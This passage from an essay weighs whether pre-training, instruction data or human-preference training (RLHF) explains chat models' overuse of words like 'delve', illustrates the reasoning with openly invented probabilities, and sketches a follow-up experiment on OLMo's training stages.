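The middle column matters most because it separates the last two explanations. Researchers have mostly had to work without it. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested Meta's Llama models and found results consistent with a role for RLHF. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that Llama's instruct version used much more than its base version. These included 28 words, nearly all of those that earlier studies had found to be more common in AI writing than in human writing.

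This is good evidence against the pre-training explanation, at least for Llama. It doesn't show whether instruction tuning or preference training is responsible, because Meta's instruct model had been through both. In a second experiment in the 2025 paper, people preferred texts with many of these words to texts with fewer. This gives some support to the RLHF explanation, which assumes such a preference, but people might like the words even if the model had learned them from its instruction data.

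Some invented probabilities show how far this gets us. Give the three explanations equal odds at the start.

| Source of the habit | Chance of a jump from base to instruct | Chance that people prefer the words | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Instruction data | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 32% |
| Human preferences | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 64% |

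RLHF is the most likely main cause, with a probability of about two in three. The word "delve" is harder to test. The 2024 paper found signs that raters treat it differently from the other overused words, and that the public has begun to notice it. People who now associate "delve" with chatbots may judge it differently from the raters of 2022, so a new preference test can't fully recover what those raters liked.

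The next step would be to fill in the middle column by counting how often the words appear in OLMo's output after each stage of training. The investigator should give every version the same tasks, such as continuing a scientific abstract, which a base model can do too. If a word appears five times per million words before a stage and 50 times per million after it, ten 300-word answers from each version would probably not contain it. In a thousand answers from each, it would appear once or twice before the stage and about 15 times after it.

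If the jump came at preference training, the investigator could remove every preference pair whose favoured answer contained one of the words, repeat that stage, and check whether the jump disappeared. A clear result would show that preference training can cause the habit, but it would still be a result about OLMo. OLMo's instruction data contains text by other models, so it might also have picked up the words at that earlier stage, regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

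The last step is to look for a document about ChatGPT itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models overuse certain words, but this doesn't establish the cause. A count of "delve" in the model's outputs just before RLHF began could refute the popular explanation. OpenAI evidently keeps such records, since it used similar ones to trace the goblins. Until it publishes that count, it is fair to say only that human feedback probably contributed to the overuse of words like "delve" in Llama and may have done the same in ChatGPT.
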